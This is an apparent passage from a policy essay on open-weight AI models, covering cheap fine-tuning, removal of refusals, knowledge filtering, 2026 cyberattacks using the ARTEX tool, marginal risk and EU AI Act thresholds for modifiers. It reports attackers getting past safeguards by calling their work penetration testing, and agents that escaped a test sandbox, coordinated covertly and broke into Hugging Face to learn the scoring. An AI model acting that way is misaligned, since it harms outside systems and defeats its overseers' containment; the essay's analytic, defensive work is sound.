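Removing refusals exposes what a model can already do, but modifiers can also cheaply make a model more capable. The best-known demonstration is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with no special training in long reasoning. They collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They then fine-tuned the Qwen model on 1,000 of these examples, chosen to be difficult, varied and well presented.

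The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $21. The researchers also used a simple method to make the fine-tuned model keep reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped. The table separates the effects of the fine-tuning and this method, and includes OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading closed reasoning model from a few months earlier, for comparison.

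| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | With longer reasoning too | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% | 73.3% |

The model went from eight correct answers to 17 on AIME, which has 30 problems. The examples probably taught it to work through a problem at length using mathematics it had picked up in pretraining, rather than teaching it much new mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 example solutions as correct. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which comes from the same project, also concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights.

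The science results also suggest that fine-tuning needs far fewer examples to improve a model's use of its knowledge than to add knowledge. The fine-tuned model beat o1-preview at mathematics but stayed well behind it on science questions, which demand more specialised knowledge. A comparable model that DeepSeek trained on 800 times as many examples scored 72.6% on AIME but only 62.1% on the science test, where it was still behind o1-preview.

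The $21 also excludes most of the work. Muennighoff and colleagues had to gather the questions, obtain 59,000 answers from Gemini and choose which ones to use. When they picked 1,000 examples at random instead, the model did about 30% worse on AIME, while training on all 59,000 was little better than training on the chosen 1,000. Because a stronger model wrote the examples, the experiment was also partly distillation. A modifier who wanted to improve a model's understanding of something dangerous would need a source of good examples, and a closed model's filters might block requests for them. But once somebody publishes a good set of examples, as Muennighoff and colleagues did, anyone can repeat the training at low cost.

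### Old weights can improve later

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. The examples that later improved it came from a Gemini reasoning model, and Google released its first such model in December, so no test before Qwen2.5's release could have included them. By the time the examples existed, Alibaba could no longer change the copies that people held.

Further training alone, on the same base model as GLM-5.2, made Z.ai's GLM-5.3 suddenly much better at exploiting browser flaws. Z.ai did this training with the staff and computers of a leading developer, but the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another well-equipped group could have tried something similar without telling anyone.

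A test before release shows only what people can get out of a model with the methods available at the time. Casper and colleagues call the capabilities it misses a "capability overhang" and say researchers understand this overhang poorly for open-weight models. A supervisor who relies on such tests should repeat them on widely held older models whenever a much better training method appears.

The problem is smaller while companies keep publishing better models, because most modifiers will download the newest one. It would grow if the leading companies stopped publishing. Other people could keep improving the last released models, so the capability lag would depend on those improvements as well as on the models themselves.

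### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

A developer can reduce this uncertainty by attacking its own model before release, using better methods than most outsiders have, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who has strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

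Some extra training was enough to make the model refuse almost no unsafe requests, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, the team also trained the model on specialist material and improved its use of a web browser. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. On OpenAI's biology tests, it beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the rest. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

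The attempt to improve the model's hacking achieved little. The team trained it on 264 practice challenges, but its score on professional-level ones rose by less than the margin of error. On simulated networks, both it and o3 failed every time unless they had hints. Other methods of drawing out hacking ability added no more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

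According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" danger level in either field. For biology, OpenAI defines "High" as giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The conclusion is credible for that model, because few attackers could match OpenAI's resources. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, and that further pretraining on the biology material OpenAI had filtered out might have achieved more.

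The result is also weak evidence about today's open-weight models. Gpt-oss gained little hacking ability because it was poor at long tasks in general and had already had extensive reasoning training. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much better at long tasks, and a modifier who starts with it has far less to add. Few developers have published comparable tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release, although the EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for developers of the most capable models to use safeguards that withstand such attacks.

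### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If refusals fail because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, a developer might do better to ensure that it doesn't. One approach is unlearning, which means training a finished model to forget. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. Other researchers have defeated leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

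O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first filtered out documents that resembled dangerous biology. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small AI classifier then checked some of them and restored those it judged harmless. The stricter filter, which didn't use the classifier, removed 8 to 9% of all documents, including many harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

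The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biology relevant to weapons, with no visible loss in other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences that developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly defeated one of the defences added after pretraining.

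An attacker would need little computing power to repeat this test, which took about 17 hours on two chips and used text amounting to less than 0.06% of the original training data. Suitable text is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection that, together with its related tests, had cost over $200,000 to make. They suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. That would put off an amateur, but perhaps not a government or a well-funded group.

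A simpler weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it is given after training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models answered well. Adding a defence after pretraining prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. Somebody who already has the right document needs the model less, which makes this weakness less serious. It matters more for models that can search the web and combine many sources on their own.

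No one knows how well filtering would work in a frontier model. The filtered models were small, weaker than other models of their size and limited to short questions. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked their own models, and Casper and colleagues' review shows why such results need outside confirmation. Casper and O'Brien led both papers, so the review's favourable view of filtering isn't independent support.

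Filtering had less apparent effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. The company filtered the model's pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology performance between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. This may be because half a collection still gives a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject altogether.

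Filtering may also work better for biology than for hacking. Much of the knowledge that helps someone attack a computer also helps a programmer write or defend software, so a developer can't remove it without making the model worse at those tasks too. Kimi K3.1 Pro remained strong at hacking even though Moonshot said it had removed hacking data. Filtering also does little about general tendencies, such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests, because they don't depend on rare facts.

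### What is cheap, what is hard and what survives

Almost anyone can get a model that doesn't refuse requests, either by spending a few dollars to alter one or by downloading a copy that someone else has altered. Compressing a model or connecting it to tools is also cheap. Drawing out a latent skill takes little computing power, but the first person to do it needs good examples and knowledge of machine learning. Adding specialised knowledge requires scarce training text and probably an expert. Raising a model's capabilities as far as OpenAI did with gpt-oss can cost millions of dollars, and almost no one can train a new frontier model.

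Cheap modifications also use far less compute than the threshold in EU guidelines. The European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model when the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack used less than a five-hundredth of that amount, and removing refusals usually takes far less.

Of the safeguards researchers have tested, only keeping knowledge out of the model has withstood long fine-tuning, and so far only in small models and one field. Premise 3 is therefore right about refusals and about abilities that are easy to elicit. It is weaker where a dangerous task depends on specialised facts that the developer has kept out of the model. A supervisor with authority over the original developer can influence whether those facts are kept out, but only before release.

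## Which dangers travel with the weights and which stay with the developer

Premise 4 of the argument is that the dangers that matter travel with the weights. This is true of misuse, because whoever holds a copy of a model decides what to do with it. It is partly true of losing control of a model, and false of accidents inside a company that has not yet released anything. Attackers used open-weight models in 2026, for instance to steal data from South Korean banks, but they also used closed models. The main public accounts don't show whether anyone had downloaded the open models' weights.

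### Where each danger arises

A supervisor of the original developer can act only on what that developer controls. For most dangers, whether the developer has control depends on who is running the model when the harm occurs.

| Danger | Who runs the model | What supervision of the original developer can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack with a downloaded model | The attacker | Tests, training data and timing before release |
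| Help with a biological weapon | The person seeking help | The same, and knowledge kept out of the model may stay out |
| Abusive images | The person making them | The training data of future models |
| Loss of control over a downloaded model | Whoever set it running | Tendencies the model acquired in training |
| Accident or secret use before release | The developer | Nearly everything, if the supervisor has access |
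| Theft of a closed model's weights | The thief | Security before the theft |

To reduce the risk of cyberattacks, a supervisor can make the developer test a model's hacking ability, delay its release or let defenders use it first. After release, only the developer of a closed model can cut an attacker off, and this is harder when the attacker is using somebody else's account.

Supervision before release could have a more lasting effect on the danger from biological weapons. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the relevant knowledge was hard to add to models trained without it, and only the original developer can choose what goes into pretraining. The evidence of this danger comes from tests of models, not attacks. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favour of open release, notes that the 2025 edition of the *International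 AI Safety Report* found AI's real-world effect on the threat from pandemic pathogens unclear. The lack of a recorded attack is only weak reassurance, since a single attack could kill a great many people.

Making abusive images requires a much less capable model. Someone can fine-tune an image generator on a few photographs of a real person and run it on a home computer. Offenders have used altered versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights have been public since 2022. Supervising today's frontier developers does little to prevent this, because the models offenders need are small, old and already in circulation.

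### Attacks with open-weight models in 2026

Much of the evidence from 2026 involves ARTEX, a free program that a Chinese security engineer published that summer. The engineer said it was for penetration testing, in which a company authorises someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. ARTEX contains no AI model, so the user connects one and types in a goal. The program then turns the model's answers into commands and runs them.

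On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about the program ARTEX (reprinted in Hays Post, *FBI warning*, 2026). Attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, energy, healthcare and other fields. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, they compromised customers of a backup service from the software company ConnectWise, then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected systems. Microsoft linked that attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026).

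The FBI also reported that Chinese models were the most common ones connected to the program on installations that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It gave no percentages, but it said attackers chose the Flash models because they were capable enough, were fairly cheap, and showed no visible safeguards when attackers described the work as penetration testing. If that is right, these attackers did not need to fine-tune away refusals. Premise 3, about how cheaply people can alter a model, then matters less to these cases than how the original developer trained it.

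The most detailed case involves attacks on several South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October, which the security company CrowdStrike examined. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker got into one bank's loan-inquiry service for brokers and another bank's mobile system for employees. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, and to a lesser extent GLM-5.3, also open-weight, and Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker seeking money, and nobody has confirmed how much data the attacker took.

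Claude's role in this case is less clear. The attacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can work with other companies' models. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) lists Claude among the tools that helped with the breach. But the requests to Claude that The Korea Times describes were for a résumé and information about where people sell stolen Korean data. These requests suggest that Claude helped the attacker, but don't show that it broke into anything.

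Spies have used similar combinations. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial language model against several high-value targets.

The broadest account is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security. It describes "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as reported by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to the wide availability of programs like ARTEX, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such resellers sell unauthorised access to company-hosted models.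 The agency found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

### What the evidence leaves open

These accounts are good evidence that attackers used open-weight models, but neither the FBI nor The Korea Times specifies whether the attackers used the developers' servers or ran the weights on rented computers. DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their weights and also sell access to the same models on their own servers. If an attacker paid DeepSeek for access, the company could have closed the account, so the fault lay in its monitoring and the danger did not depend on a download. If an attacker ran the weights on rented computers, DeepSeek could not have seen the activity, though the company renting out the computers perhaps could have.

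Many ordinary users of open-weight models never download them. On OpenRouter, an online marketplace that connects customers to hosted models, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures that Hall cites in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Attackers may well use hosted models too, but that is an inference from what customers in general do.

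Attackers used closed models too. The FBI lists Claude and OpenAI's GPT models among those that ARTEX can use. Amazon found that several groups had used ARTEX to steal login credentials for AI models on a large scale, Greig reports. The groups used the stolen access to search for more credentials, so their victims paid for the search. The NCSC did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so its account doesn't show what share of the attacks a closed-model developer could have stopped.

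It is also unclear how many of these attacks would have failed without open models. Some attackers would have turned to stolen or resold accounts, which take more effort to use and can be shut down by a developer. The security company Censys counted over 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible online by early November. That count includes any that legitimate testers set up and misses those hidden behind firewalls, so it measures how far the program had spread rather than how many attacks took place.

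The history of ARTEX itself offers a rough test of recalling something after release. Its developer took the code down on 8 October, but modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition continued to spread. ARTEX is ordinary software and far smaller than a frontier model, so copies of it are easier to pass around. Attackers could also replace it. The NCSC named five similar programs, and the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards automated attacks. ("Super Intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI in general.)

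### Losing control of a model that someone else runs

People lose control of a model when it pursues something they did not intend and they can't readily stop it. How likely this is depends partly on what the model learned in training, such as a tendency to deceive its testers, and partly on the system around it. Software called a harness can turn a model into an agent that opens files and runs programs by itself. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the harness and the infrastructure around the model. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, likewise pointed to the permissions people give an agent and to sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain it.

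Anyone who gets a model's weights also gets its tendencies, so a supervisor can require the original developer to look for dangerous tendencies before release. But whoever runs a copy chooses its harness, permissions and sandbox. A model that behaved well in the developer's tests might behave badly after a modifier fine-tunes it, connects it to a company's email and leaves it running overnight. The original developer can publish advice about these choices but can't make anyone follow it.

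How much this matters depends on which failure a supervisor fears most. danielms argues that the gravest danger requires the computing power of a frontier company, which is a good reason to worry less about somebody running a few agents at home. But smaller failures require much less computing power. A few hundred agents that break into a stranger's servers while pursuing a badly chosen goal could do serious damage, even if their operator eventually stops them. With an open-weight model, anyone who can pay for the computers could run those agents.

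### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's systems after an experimental model escaped from a cybersecurity test, as Hall recounts. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

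OpenAI chose the model, the number of agents and the barriers meant to contain them, and no downstream modifier was involved. A supervisor with enough access could have inspected those barriers beforehand, limited the number of agents or stopped the test. Afterwards, there was an identifiable company to investigate and hold responsible. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

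The break-in is a clear counterexample to the strong form of premise 4, which holds that every serious danger travels with the weights. A rule that covered only published models would not have applied to it. The break-in also supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for supervising the whole firm, since the harm came from how the company ran an unreleased model. But a supervisor with authority over the firm can prevent an accident only by looking in the right place in time.

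Theft is the danger most likely to move from the group that stays with the developer to the group that travels with the weights. It starts with a failure of the developer's security, which a supervisor can inspect. Once the weights are stolen, the supervisor has no more control over the copy than over published weights.

### The argument from marginal risk

Even a danger that travels with the weights may be a poor reason to keep a particular model closed if people could already do the same harm with existing models and tools. The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. A model that can explain how to pick a lock has almost no marginal risk if the same instructions are in every library.

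An AI Frontiers commentary uses this idea to argue that the law should allow powerful open models by default. It argues that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages and that other defences still worked. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and suppliers can control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. The commentary therefore saw little evidence in August 2025 that open models were materially raising the risk of catastrophe. It weighed this small added risk against large benefits, and concluded that governments should restrict a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures couldn't reduce. It accepted that nobody may be able to withdraw an open model if its dangers are discovered after release, and was willing to require outside testing beforehand.

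The attacks of 2026 count against the claim that AI gives criminals only negligible advantages. That claim may have been reasonable in 2025, but it does not fit the attacks that the FBI and the NCSC later described. The attacks of 2026 don't refute the claim about catastrophes, because stealing bank customers' data is not a catastrophe in that sense.

The NCSC's account also shows how someone could apply the test too narrowly. The agency found that the tools gave attackers no new capability, but it still described "an uplift in capability" because the tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little. Suppose a criminal group can afford 100 attempts a month and succeeds in one out of 50, so it can expect two successes. If an AI agent cuts the cost of each attempt by 90%, the group can afford 1,000 attempts and expect 20 successes with the same kinds of attack. An assessment that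 considers only new kinds of attack would put the marginal risk at zero, although the expected harm has risen tenfold.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Marginal risk depends on what people could already do, so the fair comparison is with the models attackers could actually get. Most attackers had no access to Claude Mythos 5, which Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched at hacking. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore have added a good deal to what they could do, even though it added little compared with Mythos 5.

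### Small additions can add up

The weakest point of the argument is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a supervisor approves any model that raises expected harm by no more than 5% over what is already available. After 15 such releases, expected harm could reach 1.05¹⁵ times its original level, or slightly more than double. The supervisor would have approved every release, although nobody would have approved the doubling if all 15 had arrived at once.

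Individual gains in capability can also be hard to tell from noise. The deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1 by only a few points on external biology tests. A gain that small is easy to dismiss, but ten successive gains of four points would add up to 40.

Recent hacking results show why the starting point of a comparison matters. Between June and November 2026, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro each raised the level of hacking ability that anyone could download. Comparing each model only with the one before would show a smaller change than comparing November with June. But not every step was small, and a competent test of GLM-5.3 alone would have caught its jump on browser exploits.

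One remedy is to measure from a fixed date. If the same supervisor allowed a total increase of 20% over the level on 1 January, three releases of 5% each would bring the total to about 16%, and a fourth would exceed the limit. This would stop the slow drift, but it could seem unfair to the fourth developer, whose model is no worse than the three before it. It also requires estimating harm to within a few percentage points, which nobody can yet do.

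A related problem arises when two developers are ready to publish similar models. Suppose expected harm rises from 100 to 140 whether one or both publish. Each can truthfully argue that its own release adds no harm if the other goes ahead. Only a supervisor with authority over both can prevent the increase. If one developer is in another country, the argument may be correct, and holding back the domestic developer would achieve little. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly told Hall that American restrictions are unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere.

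Gomes goes further and argues that restrictions may push people towards places with less oversight. Most of the evidence comes from related fields. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips despite export controls, and 69% of organisations in a Gartner survey knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not what would happen if the leading developers stopped publishing weights, because smugglers and office workers can only obtain what somebody still supplies.

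Harm does not have to rise with every release, because defenders use new models too. They can fix the flaws that last year's model was good at finding, which makes that model less dangerous. The argument that danger accumulates across releases is strongest where defences improve slowly, as in hospitals with old software or in protection against a new disease. It is a good reason for a supervisor to consider releases together, but it does not show that the total danger is already unacceptable.

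### What people gain from open weights

The break-in at Hugging Face is also one of the best examples of open weights helping defenders. When the company tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code. Hall reports that the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. An investigator and an attacker may submit the same code, and a filter that checks only the request can't easily tell them apart. The lack of safeguards that made DeepSeek's models attractive to criminals can therefore also help victims investigate attacks. Closed developers could meet some of this need by approving investigators in advance, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

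Open weights also help outside researchers. Foerster told Hall that some closed developers give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Anyone with the weights can study attacks without permission and search the model for hidden faults, such as a tendency to insert secret weaknesses into the code it writes. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, compares this with medicine and aviation, which became safer because outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because aviation also has regulators who can ground an aircraft, and no one can withdraw a model from use after people have downloaded it.

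Open weights also give stronger privacy than a contract can. A hospital that uses a closed model has to trust the developer to handle its patients' records as promised. If it runs an open model on its own computers, it can keep the records on site. This usually doesn't require a frontier model. A smaller or older one may be good enough to summarise medical notes, so a supervisor could delay the most dangerous releases and still preserve most of this benefit.

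Reducing dependence on a few companies is a stronger reason to publish the most capable models. Konwinski objects to a handful of firms deciding who may work at the frontier, and cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Governments can also interrupt access, as happened when a US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for every customer. People who had downloaded a comparable open model could have kept working.

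This dependence is greatest in countries that can't train their own models. Gomes cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of those countries offer the specialised chips AI needs. China and the United States together have 49 regions with such chips, almost as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. A ministry elsewhere can download a smaller open model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to a local language.

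Downloading a model protects its users only partly, because they still depend on someone to release the next one. AI Frontiers concedes that only firms with other profitable businesses may be willing to give away such expensive models, and perhaps only temporarily.

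## When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

Under EU law, someone who changes a general-purpose AI model enough becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on a provider's duties. This is an exception to premise 5 of the argument, that downstream modifiers lie outside the law's duties or beyond practical enforcement. But the European Commission has set the threshold so high that very few modifiers reach it. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals normally takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that would make someone a provider.

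### Where the test comes from

The AI Act imposes its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model or has one developed and places it on the EU market under their own name. In Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, legislators wrote that models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models". Under Recital 109, a modifier's duties should cover only the modification. Legislators did not specify how large a change must be to make the modifier a provider.

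In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg reject a reading of the Act that would exempt modifiers entirely. The reading is possible because the Act's article on how other companies become providers deals only with high-risk AI systems. They reject it because someone could then fine-tune one of the most capable models on hate speech, and nobody would have a duty to assess the result. The original developer would not have made the change, and the modifier would not be a provider.

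The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July, filled the gap by setting a test for when a modifier becomes a provider. The Code of Practice lists measures that a provider can take to comply with the Act but does not include this test, so a modifier needs the Code only if they are a provider under the guidelines.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. It has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission has also promised to review the guidelines as technology and the market change. In May 2026 its page for them still listed only the July 2025 text, and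 no revision appears to have been published by early December.

### The one-third test

The European Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if they significantly change how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. Systemic risk is the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models could seriously affect the EU, for instance by harming public health or security. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modifier used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

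If a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the European Commission replaces the threshold with a fixed number. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

These numbers apply only when the original model's training compute is unavailable, though some summaries, including artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), present them as the general rule. They are usually stricter. For example, if a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just below the systemic-risk threshold, a modifier who knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the figure becomes a provider at about a ninetieth of that. Developers who disclose their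 training compute therefore let modifiers use more compute before they count as providers.

The one-third test applies only to those other than the original developer and anyone working on its behalf. When the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the training takes. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, also notes this. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the base model of GLM-5.2, so under the guidelines the two are one model with one continuing set of duties. If another company had done the same training on the published weights, it would have had duties only if the training met the one-third test.

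The Commission gives three reasons for choosing a third as the threshold. A change that large is likely to alter the model enough that supervisors and other companies need new documentation. It probably also involved a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. And if the original was a systemic-risk model, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a change would affect its risks. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

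### What a new provider has to do

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only their own modification. Their copyright policy and public summary of training data cover only the data they added. The original developer keeps its duties for the original model.

If the original was a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified model is one too, and the modifier's duties are much heavier. The modifier has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The AI Office's consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), stated that the modifier would have to assess the whole modified model afresh. The final text omits that sentence but applies the full set of systemic-risk duties, and it would be hard to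 assess how a change affects the model's danger without testing the whole model.

| Modifier's position | Duties as a model provider |
|---|---|
| Change is not significant | None |
| Significant change to an ordinary general-purpose model | Documentation of the change, copyright policy, summary of added data, and an EU representative if based elsewhere |
| The same, released under a qualifying open-source licence | Copyright policy and summary of added data |
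| Significant change to a systemic-risk model, whatever the licence | All the duties for ordinary models, plus notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |

The third row reflects the Act's open-source exemption. A provider who qualifies does not have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, and does not need an EU representative. The Commission reasons that openly released models help research and already reveal much of what the documentation would contain. Publishing weights reveals little about the training data, so the duties on copyright and the data summary still apply.

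Many open-weight models do not qualify for the open-source exemption. The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires special permission once a product has a certain number of users, or if the developer charges for access. A developer may still forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, provided the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly single anyone out.

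No systemic-risk model qualifies for the open-source exemption. A developer that publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP therefore has the same legal duties as one that keeps such a model on its own servers.

### Working out the threshold

For many language models, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

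Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on one billion tokens, which is a large amount of data for fine-tuning, takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, about 24,000 times what the modifier used. If the modifier knows only that the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still about 8,000 times what they used.

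The s1 experiment, in which researchers greatly improved a Qwen model's mathematics with 1,000 examples, used even less. The Commission also allows an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed in use. The s1 team trained for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. With the figures that the Commission uses in its own example for this chip, a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and half of it in use, the result is:

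16 × 1,560 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

Alibaba says it trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The s1 team used less than 1/90,000 of that. It also used only about 1/2,700 of the lower, fixed threshold for a modifier who knows nothing about the original model's training.

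Some modifiers could cross the threshold. A laboratory might take an eight-billion-parameter model that its developer trained on six trillion tokens, and continue training it on text in the languages of the laboratory's country. The laboratory would become a provider once it had used more than two trillion tokens. Training on that scale is close to training a new model and goes far beyond what most people mean by fine-tuning.

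The threshold rises with the compute used to train the original model. The costs in this table assume the same chip, running at half its peak speed and rented for $3 an hour.

| Compute used for the original | Threshold for a modifier | Approximate rental cost of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | $170,000 |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | $1.7 million |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | $17 million |

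People who modify the most capable models can therefore use the most computing power before they have any duties. When OpenAI tried to make its gpt-oss model dangerous, it assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such an attacker could spend several million dollars modifying a model from the bottom row of the table and remain below the threshold.

The Commission defends a relative threshold as fair to people who modify small models. Training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data, so modifiers of large models would reach a fixed threshold with less data. This argument holds when someone retrains the whole model, because the number of parameters then cancels out of the formula and the test becomes whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

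But the threshold also rises when a developer trains a model of the same size for longer. For example, two models may each have 70 billion parameters, with one trained on 15 trillion tokens and the other on 60 trillion. A given fine-tuning run takes the same compute on both, yet a modifier can use five trillion tokens on the first and 20 trillion on the second before becoming a provider. The second model is probably more capable, and fairness between large and small models does not explain why its modifiers should be allowed four times as many tokens.

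### Hard cases

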